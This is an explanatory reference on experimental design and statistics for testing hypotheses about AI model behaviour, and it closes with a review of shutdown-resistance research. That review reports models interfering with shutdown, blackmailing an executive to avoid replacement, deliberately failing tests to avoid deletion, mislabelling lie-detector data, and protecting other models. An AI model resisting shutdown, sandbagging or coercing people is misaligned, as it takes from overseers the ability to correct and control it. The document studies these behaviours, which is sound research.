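| Tosses shown | Chance of predicting heads, fair-coin hypothesis | Chance of predicting heads, biased-coin hypothesis | Expected information |
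|---|---|---|---|
| HHTT | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| HHHH | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.09 bits |

After HHTT, both hypotheses predict the same behavior, so an answer reveals nothing. After HHHH, the overall chance of a "heads" prediction is 2/3. That answer raises the probability of the biased-coin hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%, leaving 0.954 bits of uncertainty. A "tails" prediction lowers it to 25%, leaving 0.811 bits. The expected information is therefore:

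1 − (2/3 × 0.954 + 1/3 × 0.811) = 0.09 bits

The same calculation applies to the invented word-problem probabilities near the start of this reference. The score on the original problems would yield about 0.007 bits, and the score on the changed problems about 0.61 bits, roughly 90 times as much.

The best sequence to show people depends on which hypotheses are being compared. HHHH separates the fair-coin and biased-coin hypotheses well, but it is among the worst sequences for separating the biased-coin hypothesis from a third one, that people track how often the coin switches sides. HTHT is best for that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues tested all 16 sequences on 351 people, and the expected information from each sequence closely predicted how much the researchers learned from it (the correlation was at least 0.857 in every comparison).

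Ouyang and colleagues also evaluated the 5–4 category design, which Medin and Schaffer had created by intuition. Among 933 designs that met the same constraints, it ranked near the bottom third. The best design reached the same level of evidence with about 10 participants instead of 30. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that researchers who rely on intuition favor items for which theories predict different categories, even when the difference in probability is small, and overlook what the remaining items could contribute.

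Wilson and Collins, by contrast, prefer looking for a visible difference in the pattern of behavior to comparing numerical fit when both are possible. Expected information is a good guide to choosing a test when one of the hypotheses is true and the programs represent them accurately, but a difference in pattern is more likely to remain if the programs contain small errors.

For some hypotheses, the range of possible inputs is too large to list. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared neural networks as models of how people recognize images. Accurate networks agree on most ordinary pictures, so the researchers generated pictures on which they disagreed. They considered expected information but found it too hard to calculate for complex networks. Instead, to find an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, they used a score whose simplest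 form is:

controversy = the smaller of P_A(7) and P_B(3)

If network A gives 7 a probability of 0.90 and network B gives 3 a probability of 0.80, the score is the lower of the two, 0.80. For a clear 7, B might give 3 a probability of only 0.01, so the score would be at most 0.01. A program started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score. When the networks confidently disagree, at least one must be wrong about what people will see, so the researcher can make the image without knowing the right answer.

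Thirty people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Networks that learn only to label images often assigned digit labels to patterns that people found meaningless. A network that learns what images of each digit look like predicted people's judgments best overall, but the networks that only label images did better on the ordinary digits. No network predicted people's judgments as well as other people did, so even the best network did not fully explain them. Controversial images show how networks generalize to unfamiliar inputs, where a network can predict people's judgments poorly even if it predicts them well on ordinary images.

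Applying the method to a language model means replacing the competing networks with the hypotheses and the people with the language model. The altered baker problem is a simple controversial input, because recall, the old template and a general procedure would each give a different answer.

In *adaptive design*, the computer chooses each question based on the answers to earlier ones. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) notes that optimal design is often most useful in this setting. For example, if early answers rule out recall, the computer can use the remaining questions to separate heuristics from a general procedure. Language models suit adaptive testing because each question can start a new conversation, so practice on earlier questions cannot affect later answers.

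The researcher still has to decide what kind of information to seek. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the total into two parts:

total information = information about which hypothesis is true + information about the parameters within each hypothesis

For example, a search that maximizes total information may use many questions to measure how often recall fails without showing whether the model uses recall. A critical test should usually prioritize information about which hypothesis is true.

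### Automated theory comparison

In June 2026, two groups published systems in which language models propose theories as programs, design experiments to tell them apart, recruit people online, analyze the results and revise the theories.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that studies how people choose between two products rated by experts of differing reliability. The researchers first tested whether AutoCog could recover known strategies from simulated choices. For each theory, they measured the squared difference between how often it chose a given product and how often the true strategy did. The average was 0.066 for the theories AutoCog started with and 0.013 for those it produced. The second average rose to 0.029 when the researchers replaced three quarters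 of the simulated choices with coin tosses. Some unusual strategies, such as going against the majority, took 20 cycles to recover instead of five, because the system favored theories already familiar from psychology.

With 250 human participants, AutoCog reduced the error of its best theory from 0.093 to 0.0097 in five cycles. In another version of the task, it produced a theory in which people become less sensitive to differences between ratings as the ratings get higher. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed this effect. The confirmation is stronger evidence than the low error because the theory made a distinctive prediction that could have failed.

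*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Auto-Psych, that chooses questions by expected information gain. In three areas of psychology, it found theories that predicted people's answers better than leading published ones. It also recovered theories that the researchers had invented to be unlike any in the literature, such as one in which a sequence of coin tosses seems more random if it has more heads, so the system was probably not just repeating theories from its language model's training data.

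The best theory of how people judge randomness had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each person, while the most complex published theory had seven in total. When the researchers removed parts of the new theory, they found that it needed much of this complexity to fit well. But they evaluated it on the same pooled data they had used to fit it, estimating statistically how well it would predict new answers. Their results for the other two areas are more convincing, because they tested those with a follow-up experiment or with questions that had not appeared in any run.

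Better predictions do not guarantee the right mechanism. In AutoCog's tests without noise, its theories made nearly the same choices as the true strategies, but a language model gave their mechanisms a similarity score of only 0.70 out of 1. One of its experiments with people ended with two surviving theories. In one, people always add up experts' ratings, giving more weight to the reliable experts. In the other, they switch between adding up the ratings and following the most reliable expert who has a preference. AutoCog can also collect answers from language models, so researchers could use it to compare theories of a network's behavior, but they would face the same uncertainty about mechanism.

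### What no behavioral test can separate

If two mechanisms give the same output for every input, as long multiplication and a complete multiplication table would, asking more questions cannot tell them apart. Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* analyzes experiments on sealed machines, in which the experimenter can enter a series of inputs and record the outputs but cannot open the machine. Suppose one machine stores only whether it has received an odd or even number of signals, and outputs "odd" or "even" accordingly. Another repeatedly counts from 0 to 3, and outputs "odd" at 1 and 3 and "even" at 0 and 2. If the first starts at "even" and the second at 0, their outputs will always match.

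Moore also proved that, for any finite experiment on a machine, some different machine would have produced the same results. But if two machines have at most n internal states each and differ in behavior, a sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs can reveal the difference. For a large neural network, n is far too big for this to be practical.

The psychologist John Anderson applied a similar argument to mental imagery in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). People take longer to decide whether two drawings show the same object when one is rotated further from the other. This suggests that they turn a picture in their minds, but they could also be updating a stored description of the object, such as a list of where its corners are, in small steps. Anderson argued that a theorist can match any picture-based account with a description-based one by changing the process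 that operates on the description. The two accounts would then predict the same answers and response times.

A theory built this way copies its rival's predictions, which is a reason to prefer the rival if it made them first. But that isn't evidence that people use pictures, and Anderson thought only physiological data could settle the question. Researchers can get the equivalent data for a neural network much more easily, by recording and changing its internal activity. They need such data when, for instance, two networks add numbers in different ways but always give the same sums.

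## Analyzing the results

A model's answers vary by chance, so a researcher has to know how much of a result could be noise. If a model gives the old answer in a share p of n independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 trials and about 3 with 1,000. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the old answer never appears, it wrongly gives a margin of zero. In that case, it is better to estimate how high the true rate could be without making zero events surprising. At a true rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 trials is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, zero events in n trials are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so 30 trials without an old answer are consistent with a rate of up to about 10%.

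### Repeated answers and new items

A thousand answers could come from 1,000 problems, or from 20 problems asked 50 times each. The second set says much less about problems in general, because answers to the same problem tend to agree. If m is the number of answers per problem and r is the correlation between answers to the same problem, then:

effective number of answers = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

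With 20 problems, 50 answers to each, and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same problem, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 39 independent ones. The margin of error is therefore about 16 points instead of 3. Asking the same 20 problems more often could never raise the effective number of answers above 40, so the researcher needs more problems.

Psychologists call a version of this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, in which a researcher treats the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they were the whole language. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) credit the psychologist Herbert Clark with first describing it in 1973. Altered versions of one problem raise the same difficulty, since a model that can't solve the original may fail all of them. One remedy is to calculate the uncertainty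 by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole problems, each with all its versions, and measuring how much the result varies between sets.

### Slips and real violations

Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is. This matters when a hypothesis rules out an answer, because a few such answers could be mistakes. For instance, cumulative prospect theory rules out a preference for the worse of Birnbaum's two urns, but someone who prefers the better urn may still pick the worse one by mistake.

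Birnbaum and Bahra separate slips from real preferences with a *true-and-error model*. They put two versions of the urn choice into each block of trials, among many other questions. The model assumes that a person has one true preference within a block, although it may change between blocks, and that errors are independent. In its simplest form, both choices have the same error rate e, which is below one half. If v is the share of blocks in which the person truly prefers the worse urn, then:

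chance of two violations = v(1 − e)² + (1 − v)e²

chance that the two choices disagree = 2e(1 − e)

The second formula does not contain v, so disagreements alone are enough to estimate the error rate. Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate this with two invented people who each complete 20 blocks.

| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with two violations | 2 | 4 |
| Blocks with one violation | 9 | 4 |
| Blocks with no violations | 9 | 12 |
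| Violations overall | 33% | 30% |
| Estimated error rate | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Double violations expected from errors alone | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Jane violates the theory more often than Joe, but errors alone can explain her answers. They cannot explain Joe's four double violations, and the model estimates that he truly preferred the worse urn in 24% of blocks.

In the real experiments, 67 of 102 students had more blocks with two violations than with none, which implies a true violation rate above one half. Only two students never violated the theory.

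Data can also refute the true-and-error model itself. The model implies that the two kinds of disagreement are equally common and that disagreements occur in fewer than half of blocks. It does not fit someone whose choices disagree in 16 of 20 blocks, 14 times in the same direction.

A researcher can adapt the design to a language model by asking each altered question twice, in separate conversations and with different wording. The design works best for questions with two options. When the model can write any number, errors toward the old answer are much rarer than errors away from it, because few mistakes will happen to match the old answer. The analysis then needs a separate rate for each kind of error.

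### Estimating a mixture of recall and reasoning

A model may recall some answers and work out others. In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced the *process-dissociation procedure* to estimate how much deliberate recollection and automatic influences of memory each contribute to people's responses. In one version, people study words such as "motel" and later complete the stem "mot". Under *inclusion* instructions, they try to use a studied word and, if they can't recall one, use the first word that comes to mind. Under *exclusion* instructions, they must avoid studied words.

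Let R be the probability that a person recollects the word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, either process produces "motel". Under exclusion, a person who recollects "motel" avoids it, so it appears only when it comes to mind without recollection:

inclusion = R + (1 − R)A

exclusion = (1 − R)A

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R, and dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − R gives A. This works because the two processes have the same effect in the inclusion condition and opposite effects in the exclusion condition.

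Altering a familiar problem has a similar effect, because recall helps on the original and hurts on the altered version. Let M be the probability that the model answers from recall, and G the probability that it works out the right answer when it doesn't. With invented accuracies of 0.90 on originals and 0.60 on altered items:

M + (1 − M)G = 0.90

(1 − M)G = 0.60

M = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

G = 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86

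Two equations with two unknowns can match almost any pair of scores, so the match is not evidence that the model mixes recall and reasoning. The rate of old answers can test that explanation because the calculation did not use it. If the model answers from recall 30% of the time, it should give the old answer to about 30% of altered items. If the old answer appears on only 5%, this kind of recall does not explain the drop. With 100 items of each type, chance would not explain the mismatch either, because the 95% interval for the recall rate M would run from about 19% to 41%, and the interval for the old-answer rate from about 2% to 11%.

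GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28 points on the hard edits by Huang and colleagues, but the model gave the old answer to only 5% of the problems.

The calculation assumes *independence*, among other things, meaning that whether the model recalls a problem is unrelated to whether it could solve it. This assumption is doubtful, because easy problems may also be common ones. Suppose a model could solve all of the easy problems and recalls half of them, but could solve only 60% of the hard ones and recalls a tenth of them. With equal numbers of each, it scores 82% on originals and 52% on altered items. The equations give the correct value of M, 0.30, but a G of 0.74 when the true average is 0.80. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman made this objection to Jacoby's procedure in 1995, and Jacoby and his colleagues defended the assumption.

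*Equal difficulty* matters more for the estimate of recall. A model that recalls nothing but solves 90% of the originals and 60% of harder altered problems would also appear to have an M of 0.30. A low old-answer rate can reveal this mistake, and new problems that need the same calculation can show how much harder the altered ones are.

The edit must also leave recall as likely as before. Suppose a model recalls 75% of the originals and solves 60% of the rest, which gives it a score of 90%. If the edit stops it from recalling anything, its score falls to 60%, and it gives none of the original answers. Recall still explains the drop, because the model had relied on it for the originals. Rewording the originals just as heavily, without changing their answers, tests for this. If accuracy stays at 90%, blocked recall is a poor explanation for the drop.

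### Splitting answers by option position

Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, tried to divide a model's answers into reasoning, memorization and guessing. They gave GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called GPQA and moved the correct answer among the four positions. They assumed that reasoning always succeeds wherever the correct answer is, that guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and that memorization always succeeds at one favored position and a quarter of the time elsewhere. This gives:

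memorization = (accuracy at favored position − accuracy elsewhere) / 0.75

reasoning = (accuracy elsewhere − 0.25) / 0.75

In one example, a model is right 80% of the time when the answer is in position A and 45% of the time otherwise. The formulas give about 47% memorization, 27% reasoning, and the remaining 27% guessing.

"Memorization" here means favoring a position, which is different from storing an answer. A model that had memorized the text of every correct option would choose it in any position, so it would score 100% reasoning under the formulas. The formulas also fail for a model with the simplest position habit, always picking A. It is right only when the correct option is in position A, so it would score 133% memorization and −33% reasoning.

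Radha and Goktas report that their model's predicted accuracies closely matched the observed ones for most questions, and that estimated reasoning had a correlation of 0.912 with accuracy. Neither result strongly supports their model, because they calculated its estimates from the same accuracies. Moving the options is a good way to measure position bias, but it can't separate recall from reasoning, since both lead to the same option.

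### What survived of GSM-Symbolic

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows how much the analysis can change a conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most models did worse when school math problems had new names and numbers. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) tested whether chance could explain the drop. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

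Most of the differences pointed the same way, so they also tested the models together. They used two sets of seven, one with the largest recent model from each family and one with the smallest, because related models are not independent evidence. The results are weak evidence of a general decline. If there were none, differences at least this consistent would occur by chance 4.7% of the time for the larger models and 7.8% for the smaller ones.

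Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers could be larger than the originals. In one problem, the original total was 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. From separate tests of addition, they estimated that larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on this problem by 4.5 points even if it always chose the right operations. Its accuracy across all the problems actually fell by 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the estimated effect was 0.8 points.

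Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and used a statistical model that accounts for which versions came from the same original. Eight models showed a significant change. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, about one would show a significant change by chance. Numbers in the new versions were larger overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change remained significant in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns.

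A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, the score of a model that gets 75% right is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and adding more versions of the same problems does not fix that. The evidence therefore supports a decline in some small models, partly due to larger numbers in the problems, but smaller declines in the other models remain possible.

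The effect of adding an irrelevant clause held up much better. Ivanova and colleagues found that it significantly lowered the accuracy of all 25 models, but what the result means is disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 945 newly written clauses, because Apple had not released the originals. Accuracy again fell sharply. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those the drop was at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

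Many of the excluded clauses could reasonably have changed the answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". This supports the explanation that models used the extra information because it seemed to matter. But with only 117 problems, the test could miss a real drop of a few points. The choice of clauses is also uncertain, since a second model that checked them kept 36% instead of 12%, and the selection may have favored clauses that are easy to ignore.

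### Deciding in advance what counts

These disputes arose partly because researchers chose their analyses and explanations after seeing results. In *preregistration*, a researcher records the predictions, the analysis and how each possible outcome will be interpreted before collecting data. An *adversarial collaboration* also requires supporters of rival theories to agree on the test. Neuroscientists did both in the Cogitate project, which compared two theories of consciousness.

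*Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for testing the two theories against each other. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results.

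Researchers who supported neither theory showed 256 people images of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while recording their brain activity. They used scanners, magnetic sensors and, in patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions revealed whether it was a face or an object, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
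| How does the activity change over time? | It lasts as long as the image | It bursts when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts as predicted |
| Which regions synchronize? | Regions at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual regions and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory, while an exploratory one fitted the workspace theory better |

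Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged both theories and declined to name a winner. The missing second burst is strong evidence against the workspace prediction, because many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared and the analysis detected both bursts elsewhere in the brain. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

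The argument continued despite agreement on the test. The New York Times (2025) describes a 2023 letter in which critics of integrated information theory objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions "quite peripheral", because deriving them from either theory takes many extra assumptions about the brain. This is another instance of Duhem's problem, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could change those assumptions and keep the core of their theory.

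Supporters of integrated information theory also objected that the synchrony analysis departed from the plan by including electrodes whose activity did not last. Ferrante and colleagues had loosened the selection rule because few electrodes covered the relevant areas, and they reported similar results when they used only responsive electrodes. Because the plan was published, readers could at least see the change and argue about its effect.

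The participants had agreed beforehand on which predictions mattered most, but not on a formula for combining the results. A likelihood ratio would require a probability for each outcome under each theory, and the predictions were not that exact. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a later plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

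Predictions about a language model can be more exact. In the invented example above, a researcher could plan in advance how to interpret the old-answer rate on 200 altered problems. A 95% interval wholly above 20% would support recall as the main cause of the drop, one wholly below 10% would count against it, and any other result would be inconclusive. The researcher should also set the accuracy on reworded problems that would rule out blocked recall, and the rules for excluding ambiguous problems and for counting a response as an old answer. The researcher can settle these details by first trying the analysis on a separate set of problems. Ferrante and colleagues did this with a third of their scanner and magnetic recordings, then fixed the analysis and applied it to the rest.

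## Testing motives: the dispute over models that resist shutdown

When a model does something its operators did not want, the right response depends on why. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. Researchers therefore look for tests in which different motives predict different behavior. Here, "motive" means the result a model's behavior serves and implies nothing about feelings.

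The best-known dispute began in 2025, when Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The researchers gave models simple math problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

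A model may resist shutdown for at least four reasons. It may be trying to keep itself running, or it may be trying to finish a task that the shutdown would interrupt. It may be unable to tell whether the task or the shutdown takes priority. Or it may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

| Change to the experiment | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Unclear priorities | Puzzle |
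|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model and tell it to allow the shutdown | Resists if the drive is strong | Resists if the drive is strong | Resists less often | Resists if the warning seems part of the puzzle |
| Say that the shutdown outranks the task | Resists if the drive is strong | Resists if the drive is strong | Complies | Complies if it treats this as a rule of the puzzle |
| Say that the shutdown means deletion | Resists more often | No change | No change | No clear prediction |
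| Shut down after the task | Resists if the drive is strong | Complies | Complies | Probably complies |
| Make allowing the shutdown the task | Resists if the drive is strong | Complies | Complies | Complies |

A "strong" drive here is one that outweighs a direct order. The last two changes separate strong self-preservation from the other explanations, and ranking the instructions separates confusion from a strong drive of either kind. A weak drive is much harder to detect, because a model with one will still obey a clear order. Only the threat of deletion could reveal weak self-preservation, and only in a version of the experiment where the model already resists some of the time.

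### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then ran the last three versions 500 times each with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The table shows how often the models complied immediately.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no advance warning | 7% | Not run |
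| Warning and instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% | Not run |
| Shutdown outranks all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace the wiped one | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | 100% | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early or save results, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it interfered with the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The two groups' rates are not comparable because Palisade counted only successful interference.

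The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive. The test in the final row is good evidence for this because the models stopped resisting once the task was done, even though they had the original instructions, which did not say that the shutdown took priority. But that test did not threaten the models with deletion, so it does not rule out a drive that only such a threat would trigger.

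The threat of deletion could have revealed only a drive strong enough to override an explicit ranking of the instructions, because the team added it to a version in which Gemini already complied every time. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. When Palisade added a similar threat, that the model would "never run again", to instructions that some models already disobeyed, interference rose substantially in every model it tested. The two results are compatible if the models have a weak preference for survival that a clear order can override.

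Palisade warned that its threat was unrealistic and that the models probably recognized the situation as fictional. One reader of the report then tried the last change in the first table, describing the exercise as a graded task in which the model would earn points for letting the shutdown happen. He found that adding the "never run again" line did not noticeably increase interference. This favors the task explanation, although he had adjusted his wording on two of the models until it worked well.

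Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the puzzle explanation. In the original version, Gemini wondered in 33% of the non-compliant runs whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, this rose to 89%. Converting these shares to numbers of runs shows what the warning changed:

| Non-compliant runs per 1,000 | Original | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini wondered about a hidden challenge | About 307 | About 142 |
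| It did not | About 623 | About 18 |

The warning removed nearly all of the failures to comply in which Gemini did not mention a hidden challenge, but only about half of those in which it did. Most of the remaining failures may therefore come from Gemini treating the notice as a puzzle. To show that this thought caused the failures, the team would also need to know how often it appeared in runs where Gemini complied.

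Clearer instructions on how to comply may also explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated this as the way to allow the shutdown. The new instructions therefore ranked the shutdown first and also told the model to keep requesting problems, which was the step that triggered the shutdown.

### Why clearer instructions did not always work

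Palisade had also tried to remove the ambiguity. In its strongest wording, it told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced interference, but the model codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task.

The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in DeepMind's environment and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small test comparing the two wordings in Palisade's environment. There, o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. The wording therefore explains at least part of the difference between the two groups' results. But DeepMind's version changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's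 message and the way the questions were presented, so the test can't identify which change mattered.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a later paper from Palisade, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models also obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the user's, so moving the instruction there should have made its priority clearer.

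Confusion alone does not explain these results. One objection is that wording a person finds clear may still be unclear to a model. Palisade has some evidence against this. When its researchers asked models to repeat their instructions and say what they had done, some repeated the instructions correctly and then reported doing the opposite. A better check would be to ask the model which instruction takes priority before the shutdown begins, since an answer given afterwards may not reflect how the model read the instructions at the time.

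The two groups disagree less than press coverage suggested. Palisade's researchers had called a survival drive one hypothesis among several, and mostly not a good explanation, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that they had claimed models may be developing one. They have since said that they and one of the DeepMind researchers both attribute much of the behavior to something like a drive to complete the task.

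### Does obeying an order rule out instrumental reasoning?

Critics of the DeepMind conclusion object that a model may work out that staying on would help it finish a task, but give more weight to a clear order. Such reasoning is *instrumental*: survival matters only as a means to something else. Theorists have long predicted that it would lead AI systems to resist shutdown, since almost any goal is harder to reach after being switched off. On this view, ranking the instructions changed which consideration determined the model's behavior, but did not show that instrumental reasoning was absent.

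One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the experiment shows at most narrow instrumental reasoning, tied to a task the user had set. He would worry more about a goal that the model carried from one situation to another. The critics answered that no such lasting goal is necessary, because a model could reach the same conclusion afresh each time it received a new task. They disagree about whether developers can reliably control a model's goals and limits by writing them into its instructions, which the shutdown experiments cannot settle.

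Researchers can still test whether an action's usefulness affects how often models take it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, some of which involved shutdown controls. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the approved method worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved method could not succeed, they took it in 37. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a threat to the existing description of high stakes made almost no difference.

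This supports the critics' claim that models respond to what helps them finish a task. The tendency has limits, though, since models obeyed the rule in more than 80% of runs even when the shortcut was the only way to succeed.

A model may also disobey because it doubts that the order is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of ordinary programming work and gave seven models a way to verify the sender. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 47.5% of cases in earlier runs without verification, compared with 11.7% when it could verify the sender. Some models verified the order and still continued, often saying that they wanted to finish, so doubt was not the only cause.

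Without verification, the models that most often obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to obey fake ones hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Qwen stopped for none. A model can therefore have a high compliance rate because it readily follows any instruction.

Biyani and colleagues also found the least resistance when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. The task explanation and self-preservation both predict this result. The message removed the reason to finish the work, and it also removed the threat to the model because, unlike most of the others, it did not tell the model to terminate.

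### Blackmail without a conflict of goals

In 2025, Anthropic reported a case that is harder to explain as a conflict between instructions. Its researchers placed models in a fictional company, where they learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Most still resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed the goal conflict by giving them no explicit goal and saying that their replacement would have the same priorities.

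This result fits self-preservation, and neither an unfinished task nor a clash between the model's goal and the company's can fully explain it. Anthropic acknowledged other possible explanations. Some models distrusted the claim that the replacement had the same priorities, and others reasoned that their removal would harm the company. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role.

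*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it described it as a test. The puzzle explanation would suggest the opposite pattern for the math problems, since a model may try harder to beat an obstacle that it takes for a puzzle but behave better when it suspects a test of its conduct. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the gap does not prove that the beliefs caused the difference in behavior.

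A later, smaller replication tested five newer models on the blackmail scenario and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action, so the original result does not apply to all current models. Simple warnings had little effect on the other three, but ranking the model's goals reduced harmful actions, and more specific rankings reduced them further. The effect of ranking leaves open the same question as the shutdown experiments.

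### Changing who bears the cost

Another way to test for self-preservation is to keep the decision the same and change the model's role in it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher. Each model judged each case twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. Most models reversed their recommendation in their own favor in more than 40% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%.

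Neither an unfinished task nor an unclear ranking of instructions predicts this reversal. But a model told that it is one of the two systems may just be arguing for its assigned side, as a debater would. Migliarini and colleagues partly addressed this by asking models to judge the same cases as outsiders. The outsiders' choices usually matched those that models made as the replacement, so the bias came mainly from the current system's resistance. Equal advocacy for both sides would not produce this pattern, though a model could still play one role more forcefully than the other.

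Zhang and colleagues observed what models did as well as what they recommended. They tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person left the model to make a decision about itself, using matched pairs of scenarios that differed in who stood to lose.

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | A high score leads to the model's deletion: 24% | The score has no consequences: 5% |
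| Mislabel data for training a lie detector | It will monitor the model: 21% | It will monitor another model or a person: 7% |
| Protect a service from a cost cut | The service is the model itself: 51% | The service is an ordinary tool: 64% |
| Keep memory that the model should delete | It holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |

The first two pairs suggest self-preservation, while the last two show that models also resist when something else is at stake. The difference between the model and the ordinary tool was not statistically significant. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes related experiments in which models acted to save other models from shutdown, which self-preservation alone would not predict.

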